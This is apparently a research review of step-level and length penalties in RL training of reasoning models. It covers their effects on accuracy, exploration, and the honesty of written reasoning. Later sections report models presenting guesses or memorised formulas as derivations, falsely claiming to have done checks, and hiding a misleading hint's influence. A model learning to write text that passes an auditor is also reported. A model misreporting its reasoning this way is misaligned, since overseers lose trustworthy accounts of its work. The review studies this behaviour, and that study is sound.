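| Derivation only | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |

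Dropping the failed attempt lowers the reward under the first reading and raises it under the second. Dropping the plan raises the reward even though the judge rated the plan useful, because κ penalises every step.

The penalty weights matter less than they seem to. Replacing one of six useful steps with a mechanical step lowers the reward by 17%, and replacing it with an error lowers it by 22%. A line of correct arithmetic therefore lowers the reward almost as much as a mistake does, and the reward depends mainly on whether the judge labels each step useful.

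The gate also interacts with GRPO's normalisation. If only one of eight solutions is right, its credit is 2.65 whether its reward is 0.146 or 0.743, so a messy search that succeeds gets as much credit as a neat derivation. If all eight are right, those with below-average rewards get negative credit. The penalties therefore act mainly on problems the policy already solves, and discourage exploration less on problems it rarely solves, where exploration is most likely to be needed.

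### What the penalty stage changed

*SCOPE-RL* raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four tests to 66.35%, using training problems from the DAPO-Math collection. Training on right answers alone reached 55.80%. Almost all of the difference came from the sub-questions. The next table shows the effect of the second stage alone. Big-Math is another collection of problems, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

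| Setting | Accuracy before and after the penalty stage | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math | 65.86% → 66.35% | 6,948 → 5,815 |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 62.36% → 64.79% | 6,245 → 5,994 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math, GSPO | 66.04% → 66.93% | 7,460 → 5,836 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DAPO-Math | 30.39% → 32.06% | 9,367 → 7,852 |

In the first row, solutions became 16% shorter and accuracy rose by only 0.49 points. About three quarters of that gain came from three more right answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy did not fall in any of the four settings, which is better evidence than the size of any one gain. The gains are hard to attribute to the step labels, because the second stage also doubled the maximum solution length during training, and no run continued from the same checkpoint with a reward for right answers alone.

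Other versions of the second stage did worse. Each row below except the first gives the result of further training from the same checkpoint.

| Second stage | Accuracy | Steps labelled useful | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| Full reward | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Without the share of useful steps (S) | 58.81% | 58.84% | 4,281 |
| Without the penalties (Φ) | 60.86% | 61.00% | 5,328 |
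| Without the length factor (κ) | 63.33% | 62.37% | 7,882 |
| One overall score from the judge | 63.98% | 64.14% | 7,277 |
| Penalty for overlong solutions | 59.81% | 58.97% | 6,424 |

Training with any version of the reward except the full one lowered accuracy. The largest drop, 7 points, came from removing the credit for useful steps while keeping the penalties and the length factor. Without that credit, the reward encouraged the policy to write less but did not encourage it to keep the useful steps.

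The 5.5-point loss in the row without Φ is harder to explain. In the worked example, Φ changed the reward by at most 14%, and S already penalises every step that is not useful. A loss this large from removing such a small factor suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. The table has only one figure per version, so its differences of two or three points are weak evidence that one version is better than another.

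### What a policy learns about doubt

The instructions for the judge that evaluates finished models list words such as "wait" and "actually" as possible signs of a reversion. They also give this label top priority, so a step that fits both this label and another counts as a reversion. A doubt that uncovers a real mistake does not fit the definition and can count as useful.

As with other hindsight labels, training can only teach the policy how often doubt helps on average, and doubt must help fairly often to raise the average reward. Adding one reversion to a solution of 30 useful steps lowers its reward by about 4.5%, and adding one redundant check lowers it by nearly as much. In the earlier example of a model whose checks raised its accuracy from 90% to 93%, the average reward would fall slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89 of the reward for a correct solution without the check. Ignoring GRPO's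 scaling, the policy would get a higher average reward if it stopped checking, even though it would make more errors.

On a hard problem, expressing doubt is more likely to be worth the penalty, because it can lead the model to correct a wrong answer and earn a positive reward instead of 0. But a model that learns to avoid doubt on easy problems may also avoid it on hard ones.

*SCOPE-RL* prints three solutions to one problem, which asks for the degree of a sum of three fractions that always equals 1. The degree is 0. The policy trained only on right answers first concludes that it is 2, tries some numbers, writes "Wait, that gives 1?" and finds its mistake. The policy from the first stage gets 0, remarks that this seems surprising and confirms it with numbers. After the penalty stage, the policy gets 0 and still runs a quick numerical check, but no longer expresses surprise. In this example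 the penalties removed the words of doubt and left the check. (Whether that makes the written reasoning less truthful is a separate question.)

Nobody has tested how accurate the reversion labels are. Two experts sorted 1,250 steps into useful and not useful. The judge's labels matched their consensus on 88% of steps, and the experts agreed with each other on 90%. But the experts did not separate reversions from other unhelpful steps. The comparison also used Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that scored the finished models, rather than GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the training labels.

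### Using attention to decide which steps to penalise

Having a second model label every solution takes a lot of compute. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the signal from the policy's own attention heads. Reasoning models think at length and then write a short final solution. The researchers looked for heads that concentrate on the steps that solution needs while the model is writing it.

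To find those heads, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label each step of correct solutions as necessary, redundant or uncertain, and kept only unanimous labels. The labelling instructions are more lenient than most schemes towards several kinds of step. Core planning counts as necessary, as does a check that corrects an error. An exploratory step that is relevant, correct and informative counts as uncertain, so it is left out of the comparison between necessary and redundant steps. However, a step with incorrect statements counts as redundant if it makes no effective progress. "Perhaps one of the numbers is 9" could be redundant under that rule, although the line that rejects 9 might count as exploration.

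Nie and colleagues used only problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight. They explain that exploration on harder problems can look redundant but still contribute to the solution. Even on these easy problems, the three labellers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The best single heads gave a necessary step more attention than a redundant one in about 95% of pairs. Training then works as follows:

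1. A correct solution earns a little less the longer it is compared with other correct solutions to the same problem. Its credit is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group.
2. Three of the heads give each step a score, based on how much attention it gets from the final solution.
3. If the solution's credit is positive, low-scoring steps get less of it.
4. If the credit is negative, high-scoring steps get none of the penalty.

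Every step in a wrong solution still gets the same credit, because the researchers consider sorting those steps too unreliable. The cut-off between low and high scores is lower on harder problems, in proportion to the square of the policy's success rate. On a problem the policy solves half the time, a step needs only a quarter as much attention to pass the cut-off as on one the policy always solves.

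The right comparison is with the same length penalty applied evenly to all steps. The table averages six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Even length penalty | With attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5%, 8,005 tokens | 62.2%, 4,046 tokens | 61.8%, 3,114 tokens |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.2%, 6,561 tokens | 73.7%, 4,233 tokens | 73.1%, 2,922 tokens |

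Using the attention scores shortened the text by another 23% to 31% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. The smaller model improved on its starting point by 7.3 points with the scores and by 7.7 with the even penalty, so the scores did not cause the improvement. Protecting the high-scoring steps does seem to help accuracy, since the smaller model reached 60.5% with only the third rule and 61.8% when the fourth was added, at nearly the same length.

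Scoring steps by the attention they receive from the final solution can undervalue steps that helped the search. A failed attempt will tend to score low even if it led the policy to the right method, because the final solution need not mention it. Nie and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 30% of steps from finished reasoning on AIME 2024 and found that the model could still write a correct final solution about as often. Like the compression tests on finished solutions, this does not show which steps the model needed in order to find the answer.

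### Penalties on length alone

A plain length penalty penalises a repeated line and a failed attempt of equal length by the same amount. Its effect depends on the size of the penalty and on how much waste the solutions contained before training. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters received 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was right. After 50 training steps, its solutions to grade-school problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its reward had still risen, because saving 49 tokens added 0.245 and losing 18.3 points of accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

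Longer reasoning contains more waste, so a length penalty can help at first and do harm later. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training with two kinds of length penalty. At first, longer solutions were less likely to be right. The correlation then moved towards zero, so shorter solutions were no longer more likely to be right. A stronger penalty shortened solutions faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

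Average accuracy can obscure which tests a model does worse on. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports results by test for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same rewards for answers and steps but different length penalties. The adaptive penalty uses the paper's measure of how much each step contributes. The four tests are ordered roughly from easy to hard, and the token counts are averages over these four and two others.

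| Length penalty | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 77.2% | 32.5% | 24.4% | 6,613 |
| Fixed amount per step | 83.7% | 72.8% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 2,930 |
| Uniform across steps | 86.4% | 77.8% | 32.9% | 25.4% | 5,499 |
| Adaptive | 86.5% | 78.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 4,367 |

The fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 2 points on MATH-500 and by 7.3 points on AIME 2024, where the policy lost more than a fifth of its right answers. Testing only on MATH-500 would have suggested that the penalty more than halved the text with little loss of accuracy. The adaptive penalty removed a third of the text with no clear loss of accuracy, but because it cut less than the fixed one, we can't tell from the table whether accuracy held up better because of the kind of penalty or its strength.

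The same penalty can also produce different results in different studies. Luo, Liu and colleagues (*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, 2026) and Nie and colleagues both tested the length penalty from step 1 above, or a close variant, on the same 7-billion-parameter model. In Nie and colleagues' test, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 52.9% to 58.5% as solutions shrank by 29%. In Luo and colleagues' test, it fell from 50.6% to 50.2% as solutions shrank by 8%. The two groups used different training problems and settings. A rise in accuracy under a length penalty may therefore come from the ordinary reward for right answers, which can make up for some of the harm the penalty does.

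Some methods set the target length from the policy's own shortest correct solutions. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked the shortest correct solution that a policy had written to each problem. Over about 55 training steps, the average length of these shortest solutions fell from 5,500 tokens to 1,000, while the average across all solutions fell only from 8,000 to 6,300. The researchers treat the gap as inefficiency. Part of it is probably luck, because the shortest of many correct solutions is likely to be one where the policy tried the right method first. Luo and colleagues also measure excess length from the shortest correct solution, but they penalise it only when the policy is doing better on that problem than it has in the past.

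A penalty aimed only at repetition can also penalise valid steps. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards longer reasoning but penalises repetition so that the policy cannot earn the reward by padding. The policy still wrote repetitive text to reach the required length when the repetition threshold was loose, but accuracy suffered when it was strict. The researchers think the strict penalty was catching valid steps.

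### Penalties on doubting and changing course

Some developers penalise words that signal a second thought. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training reduced the reward for a correct solution in proportion to how many times it used words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The method follows *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which adjusts the penalty to the complexity of the problem. Counting words takes little compute, but it penalises a "wait" that leads to a corrected error as much as one that leads nowhere. A model can also avoid the penalty by checking its work without using the words. Nie and colleagues did not penalise particular words, yet such phrases became much rarer during their training too. Their list included "alternatively" and "another approach", which signal a new idea more than a doubt.

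The case for discouraging models from changing approach comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They split the reasoning of open models into "thoughts", each pursuing one approach, and found far more changes of approach in wrong solutions than in right ones. They call this underthinking, because the models seem to give up on promising approaches too soon. In over 70% of wrong solutions, at least one abandoned thought could have led to the right answer.

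That last figure is probably too high. Two language models, given the right answer, judged whether each thought was promising, and in a test they approved about 18% of the thoughts that had led to wrong answers. If a solution contains ten hopeless thoughts and the judges' mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that they will approve at least one. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also finds that early switching is more common in wrong answers, but it is more common on harder problems too. A model that has no good approach will both switch often and fail. *SmartSwitch* stresses that switching is not a fault in itself.

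Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no training. They made words such as "alternatively" about 20 times less likely, relative to other words, for the first 600 tokens of each thought. The table shows results on AIME 2024.

| Model | Accuracy | Pass@16 | Switching words per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% → 44.1% | 62.7% → 74.0% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 81.7% → 83.0% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
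| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 89.8% → 89.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Pass@16 did not fall for any model. Discouraging switches within one attempt left the model free to start the next attempt with a different idea, so it pursued ideas further without trying fewer of them overall. But the largest gain came with the smallest drop in switching, so fewer switches may not be the whole explanation. The models' weights also never changed, whereas a training penalty on the same words would last beyond the first 600 tokens of a thought and could change which ideas the model considers.

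*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) gives a condition for when a change of approach helps. Suppose a model has two attempts at a problem. It chooses approach i with probability πᵢ, and that approach works with probability θᵢ. If the first attempt fails, changing approach beats trying the same one again when

Σ πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)(average success of the other approaches − θᵢ) > 0.

Suppose one approach works 60% of the time and another 20%, and a model gets a second attempt if its first fails. If it starts with each approach equally often, switching after a failure gives it a 68% overall chance of success, compared with 60% if it retries the same approach. If it starts with the better approach 90% of the time, switching still gives 68%, but retrying gives 79%. A penalty on switching therefore helps a model that usually starts with the better approach and hurts one that often starts with the worse one.

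### Whether penalties narrow the search

A policy can keep its average accuracy and still lose the ability to solve some hard problems. The usual test for this is pass@k with a large k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *SCOPE-RL* reports it on three small sets from AIME. On AIME 2025-I, which has 15 problems, pass@128 fell from 93.33% (14 problems) before the penalty stage to 80.00% (12) after it, compared with 86.67% (13) for a policy trained on outcomes alone. The next table gives the total solved across all three sets, out of 60 problems.

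| Policy | 1 attempt | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 15 | 25 | 36 | 39 | 41 |
| Right answers only | 31 | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| Before the penalty stage | 37 | 48 | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| After the penalty stage | 35 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |

With up to 32 attempts, the last two policies solve about the same number of problems. With more attempts, the policy from before the penalty stage solves three more. This would be expected if the penalties made rare approaches rarer, and *SCOPE-RL* describes the result as trading some diversity of solutions for cleaner ones. The difference could also be chance. A policy that solves a problem once in 200 tries has only a 47% chance of solving it within 128, so the number of such problems solved can change even if the policy doesn't.

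Other studies find losses of similar size, or none. *RoRecomp* (2025), which shortens reasoning by changing how it groups sampled solutions for training, lowered pass@32 by 1.4 points on one model and 1.8 on another, while ordinary accuracy held or rose. Luo and colleagues write that a plain length penalty consistently lowers pass@16, but on AIME 2024 the fall from 80% to 76.7% amounts to a single problem, and on three of their six tests pass@16 did not change. The penalty also barely shortened the AIME solutions, so it was a weak test. Nie and colleagues found that pass@k after their training matched or beat the original model at nearly every k up to 128. They did not compare it with the same training without penalties, the comparison that revealed the loss in SCOPE-RL.

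Luo and colleagues have stronger evidence on the cause. They measured entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its choice of the next token over many options. In both versions of their method, a larger length penalty led to lower entropy. They then rewarded entropy, mainly or only on problems where the policy was doing worse than average. The version that rewarded it on all problems, but five times as strongly on hard ones, shortened solutions on AIME 2025 by a third and solved 21 of the 30 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 19 for the original model.

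An experiment in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee et al., 2026) suggests how removing dead ends could have this effect. The researchers trained small models to find a path through a graph from examples that showed only the successful path. At the first fork, nothing in the preceding steps explained which branch to take. During training, single-attempt accuracy improved, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. The models became highly confident at the fork, even when they chose the wrong branch. When the examples ran backwards from the target, which removed the fork, pass@k stayed near 100%. Reinforcement learning produced the same contrast.

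Penalising failed attempts favours solutions like those examples, which contain the right choice but omit the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. This link is an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues did not train with such penalties, but it fits the earlier finding that models learned to search better from records that included dead ends.

### When a penalty appears safe

Text after the first right answer is the safest to penalise, because the answer didn't depend on any search in it. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a model solving one AIME problem reached the answer, 116, and then verified it seven more times unnecessarily. One version of the training reduced this to three checks and another to none. On MATH-500, the trained models kept their original accuracy at all five levels of difficulty and still wrote more on harder problems. But training uses the answer key to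 identify the text after the right answer, and the trained model has to detect without it when it can stop.

Penalising these steps is also safer on easy problems, where the policy needs less exploration. *Apriel-Reasoner* applies this idea by scaling its penalty for correct solutions near the maximum length in proportion to the policy's success rate, so a problem solved one time in eight carries an eighth of the full penalty. Wrong solutions always receive the full penalty, however, even when they come from a long search on a hard problem. SCOPE-RL's gate avoids this extra penalty, though a failed search still scores below any success in its group.

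The effect of a penalty also depends on the starting policy. When *SCOPE-RL* mixed its two stages, so that penalties began before the policy had learned to solve the harder problems, accuracy ended at 60.98%, more than five points lower than when the stages ran in sequence. A penalty can still be too strong for a capable policy. Nie and colleagues had to halve the length penalty for their 7-billion-parameter model because the setting that worked for their smaller model severely damaged the larger one's accuracy.

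None of these conditions guarantees that the model will keep exploring a wide range of solutions. SCOPE-RL met most of them, and its model may still have lost the ability to solve a few hard problems. That loss hardly matters for a product that answers once, but *SCOPE-RL* recommends the checkpoint from before the penalties for anyone who plans to sample a hundred solutions to a difficult problem and check them all.

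## Whether the treatment of such steps affects honesty

After SCOPE-RL's penalty stage, the policy still checked a surprising answer with numbers but no longer wrote that it was surprising. The text may have become less truthful, or the surprise may have been a habit of phrasing that recorded nothing. Telling these apart takes a definition of honesty that researchers can measure:

- The written reasoning reports the search that took place. If a model tried 9 before finding 7 and 13, or took its answer from a hint in the question, the text mentions it.
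- The text marks guesses as guesses.
- Stated confidence matches accuracy. When a model says it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time.

A model can fail all of these without intending to deceive, and it can pass one while failing another. For example, it might state an accurate 60% confidence in an answer it remembered but present the memory as a calculation.

Reporting the search is the hardest of these to measure, because part of the search happens inside the network and is never written down. Researchers therefore introduce an influence and check whether the text mentions it, or test whether the text helps someone predict what the model does next. The standard applies more to the reasoning trace than to the final write-up. A textbook proof can omit its author's dead ends without misleading anyone, because readers don't expect it to record how the author found the proof.

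### Two opposing arguments

Suppose a policy cannot derive an answer but can make a good guess. It can write "perhaps the answer is 40,000" or "the answer is therefore 40,000", and the outcome reward is the same. If the step scorer penalises the first line for being speculative but not the second, training favours the second. The policy then guesses as often as before but states more of its guesses as conclusions. SCOPE-RL's "reversion" label similarly discourages the policy from expressing a doubt that turns out to be needless.

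The opposing argument is that rewarding a policy for expressing doubt can make its expressions of doubt uninformative. Suppose a policy writes "perhaps" before a fifth of its claims, and half of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. Readers can then use "perhaps" to identify the claims that need more care. If the policy learns to write "perhaps" before every claim, only 14% of the marked claims are wrong, and readers can no longer use the word to tell which claims are less reliable. Rewarding checks has the same weakness, because the easiest checks to write are ones that cannot fail.

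| | Penalising doubt and dead ends teaches concealment | Rewarding them teaches display |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Models guess as often but flag fewer guesses, and stated confidence rises above accuracy | Models hedge and check more, but hedged claims are no likelier to be wrong than plain ones, and the extra checks catch nothing |
| Evidence against it | Plain claims stay as reliable as before, because the model dropped only needless doubts | Hedged claims stay much less reliable than plain ones, and checks keep catching errors at the same rate |

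Both arguments could be right, since they concern opposite treatments of neutral steps. Counting neutral steps as right can also do harm more directly, because one of PRM800K's definitions of "neutral" includes "subtly misleading" steps.

### Answers reached by guessing and checking

Current models often reach right answers without deriving them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert-written questions. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it relied on guessing, search or memory at the step the problem was meant to test. They used a smaller set of textbook problems as a control.

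The shortcut rate was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE. Part of that rise comes from including older, weaker models at the harder levels. With only the strongest model from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Among answers that a normal test would mark correct, the share reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

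Ren and colleagues sorted 682 of the shortcuts by type. About 29% were plain guess-and-verify, where the model proposes an answer and checks only that it fits the conditions. Another 43% asserted or fitted a formula instead of deriving it. Guess-and-verify was most common in chemistry (60%), where a model can recall a plausible compound and test it against one given number. The breakdown is rough, because an early version of the audit agreed only weakly with human experts on which type of shortcut a solution used.

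The audit was a vote among three language models. Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts with expert labels on 300 solutions. The audit missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, so the true rates are probably higher.

#### Why the shortcut rate is not a dishonesty rate

Ren and colleagues aimed to measure missing derivations, and candour makes little difference under their rules. A declared estimate counts as sound, but skipping required work counts as a shortcut even when the model does so openly. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing and checking an answer. Another, asked for the longest tour of 1,038 points on a circle, wrote that the maximum "is known to be" a certain formula, then tested it on three small cases. Both count as shortcuts, although only the first was presented as a guess. The paper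 does not report separate totals for disclosed and undisclosed guesses, so readers cannot tell how often models guess without disclosing it.

In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1,867. An expert caught the false claim by doing the arithmetic, but the automatic auditor accepted it. Ren and colleagues explain that the auditor judges whether text looks like a derivation, whereas experts check whether the model did the work. If a developer used such an auditor's verdicts as a reward, the model being trained could avoid penalties by writing text that looks more like a derivation.

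A scorer that looks only for errors would be no better. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It flagged 85.3% of the shortcut solutions, but also 53.0% of the sound ones, usually for small slips.

Ren and colleagues also tried to discourage shortcuts through instructions alone. The strictest version told models to commit to a method, label each key step as derived or guessed, and write that they could not solve the problem rigorously if any key step was a guess. The shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the rate at which models declined to answer rose from zero to 22.5%. Correct answers with a sound derivation fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Discouraging guesses therefore led to many admissions, which counts against the idea that it always leads to concealment. But every version of the instructions let the model decline. Ren and colleagues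 warn that models might hide their shortcuts without that option, but they did not test this. Some of the fall in the shortcut rate could also be due to models hiding shortcuts better, because the auditor misses many of them.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on final answers causes the behaviour. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.1, while admitting defeat earns nothing. In their comparison of successive models, the shortcut rate fell with each new GPT and Gemini version, and fell from 50.3% to 20.4% across three versions of Claude Opus before rising to 35.2% in the next. This neither confirms nor refutes the conjecture, because developers change many things between versions. If the conjecture is right, ignoring neutral steps and rewarding only answers is not a safe default for honesty either.

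### Honesty before and after length penalties

The closest evidence on penalties comes from training models to write less, so it is only indirect evidence about neutral steps.

Earlier research had found that training pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative to overseers. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether pressure for brevity has this effect. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in three ways. The first method cut off solutions at a fixed length, the second rewarded solutions for matching a length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded solutions for being shorter than others to the same problem. They used three target lengths for the second method, which made five settings per model and fifteen in all.

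Their first measure is how well the reasoning helps a reader predict the model. Other language models see the trained model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without its written reasoning. The score is

(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If predictions are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 75% with it, the score is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%.

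The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, training towards a target length shortened the text by about 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to around 21%. Most of the drop came from the answers, which varied more when the model saw the same question repeatedly. Before training, Olmo almost always followed a patient's glucose level and named it as the reason. After training with the middle target length, it still named glucose, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, and the score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The text no longer described how the model decides, even though training had not removed any admission or doubt from it.

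Brevity did not always have this effect. On Qwen3-8B, rewarding relative shortness cut the text by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across the fifteen settings, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

#### Hints that disappear from the reasoning

The second measure tests more directly for concealment. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading sentence to 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most of the user's colleagues favour a wrong answer. Another model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the sentence had influenced the answer. The detection score, where 1 is perfect, fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models. With the tightest target, 512 tokens, it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

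The researchers then read the responses that gave the suggested wrong answer. On Qwen3-8B, the share in which the reasoning appeared to ignore the suggestion rose from 6% to 40%. On Qwen3-4B, the reasoning more often mentioned the suggestion but treated it as agreement with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds (37% of these responses, up from 11%). One such line reads, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

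The concealment argument predicts this result, in which models present borrowed answers as ones they derived. Some of those responses may be truthful, since a model can reach a wrong answer by itself and then notice that it matches the suggestion. In a test with hints about a user's opinions, no trained model lost more than 0.08, even when writing up to 70% less text. The shortest traces still opened by summarising the user's views. An admission takes only a sentence, so a length penalty need not remove it.

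#### Admitting that a question has no answer

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models admit that a passage does not contain the answer to a question. The table compares models before and after training towards a target length, the method that did the most damage in the medical test.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.0% | 34.6% |
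| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.8% | 79.0% |

The smallest model became much less willing to admit that it could not answer. Telling it to be concise, without training, lowered the rate of such admissions only to 48.8%, so short text alone does not explain the drop. The largest model admitted it slightly more often. Size may explain the difference between the models, but their earlier training also differs. A higher rate does not necessarily mean better judgement, because the test contains only unanswerable questions and a model that declined everything would score 100%.

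Neither study measured stated confidence, so they leave open whether a length penalty makes models overconfident.

### Whether written doubt carries information

Both arguments depend on what a reader can learn from doubts and dead ends. If a reader learns nothing from them, neither removing nor rewarding them affects honesty.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by editing finished reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions, and GPT-4.1 removed one kind of text from the model's reasoning. The original model then read the edited version and gave an answer and a confidence level. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last column shows the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

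| Reasoning the model sees | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 78.2% |
| Without words such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 83.7% |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 73.4% |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 68.9% |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning barely changed accuracy but nearly quadrupled the calibration error. With only the supporting argument left, the model's confidence was no better calibrated than with no reasoning at all. A labeller who asked only whether the removed steps helped reach the answer would have called them useless, even though the model needed them to calibrate its confidence.

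Removing the hedging words made the model overconfident but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It mostly chose between 95% and 65% confidence, and the 95% answers were usually right. So the dead ends seem to carry more information than the hedges. Penalizing "maybe" could therefore affect honesty differently from penalizing failed attempts, even if a labelling scheme puts both in one class.

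These were edits to finished text, and training might have other effects. More text did not always help either. When Yoon and colleagues made models think longer by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested older models and found that deeper reasoning made them more confident on one set of questions that they always got wrong.

One reason to worry that expressed doubt may be only display is how common it has become. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of responses, depending on the test, and the ordinary ones in 4–28%. But the reasoning models' confidence matched the strength of their reasoning no more often than the ordinary models' did, as judged by GPT-4o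 (66.1% versus 67.9% on one mathematics test).

That second comparison is weak evidence. The judge could see the right answer, and 99.6% of the text-only responses it called well calibrated were correct. A well-calibrated model that says it is 50% sure should be wrong half the time, so the judge was probably assessing correctness instead of calibration. The comparison also covers models whose training differed in many ways, and none of that training rewarded doubt itself.

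Some evidence suggests that expressed doubt is a better sign of a hard problem than of a wrong attempt. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports more doubt words in wrong answers than in right ones under both training methods it compares. But when Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight attempts at the same problem by one reasoning model, attempts that expressed doubt were right about as often as the others. A reader could therefore use doubt to decide which problems to check, but not to choose among several attempts at the same problem.

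#### Training doubt away

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues told models to reason without expressing doubt, kept 800 solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model then solved 43.3% of AIME 2024 problems, down from 80.0%. It questioned its work less while making more mistakes, so a reader who relied on written doubt would have had less warning of errors. This is an inference, because the researchers did not measure confidence.

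In the same paper, only 24.4% of the corrections prompted by doubt alone, with no visible error, interrupted reasoning that was wrong.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 solutions that a model wrote while it could see the correct solution. These solutions were correct, but they presented a result the model already had as if it had reasoned its way there. They averaged 8.8 doubt words, compared with 182.5 in ordinary solutions. After the training, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on 800 ordinary solutions left it at 51.0%. The model had learned to write as if it knew the answer on problems where it did not. The two sets of solutions also differed greatly in length, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop.

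### Rewarding accurate confidence instead

A developer can also leave doubtful steps unlabelled and reward the model for knowing how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used the reward

C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts.

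If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, ordinary training gives it an average reward of 0.6 regardless of the stated confidence. Under the new rule, the average reward is 0.20 for claiming certainty, 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.11 for stating 10%. Overstating and understating confidence both reduce the reward, which no fixed label for doubtful steps can achieve.

An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p as its confidence. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a worse answer because it is more certain that answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove this for the Brier score and similar bounded scoring rules, and show that it fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit.

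The model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. In the table, "Analysis" means that the model writes about its uncertainty before stating its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
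| Right answers only, analysis added at test time | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, no analysis at test time | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

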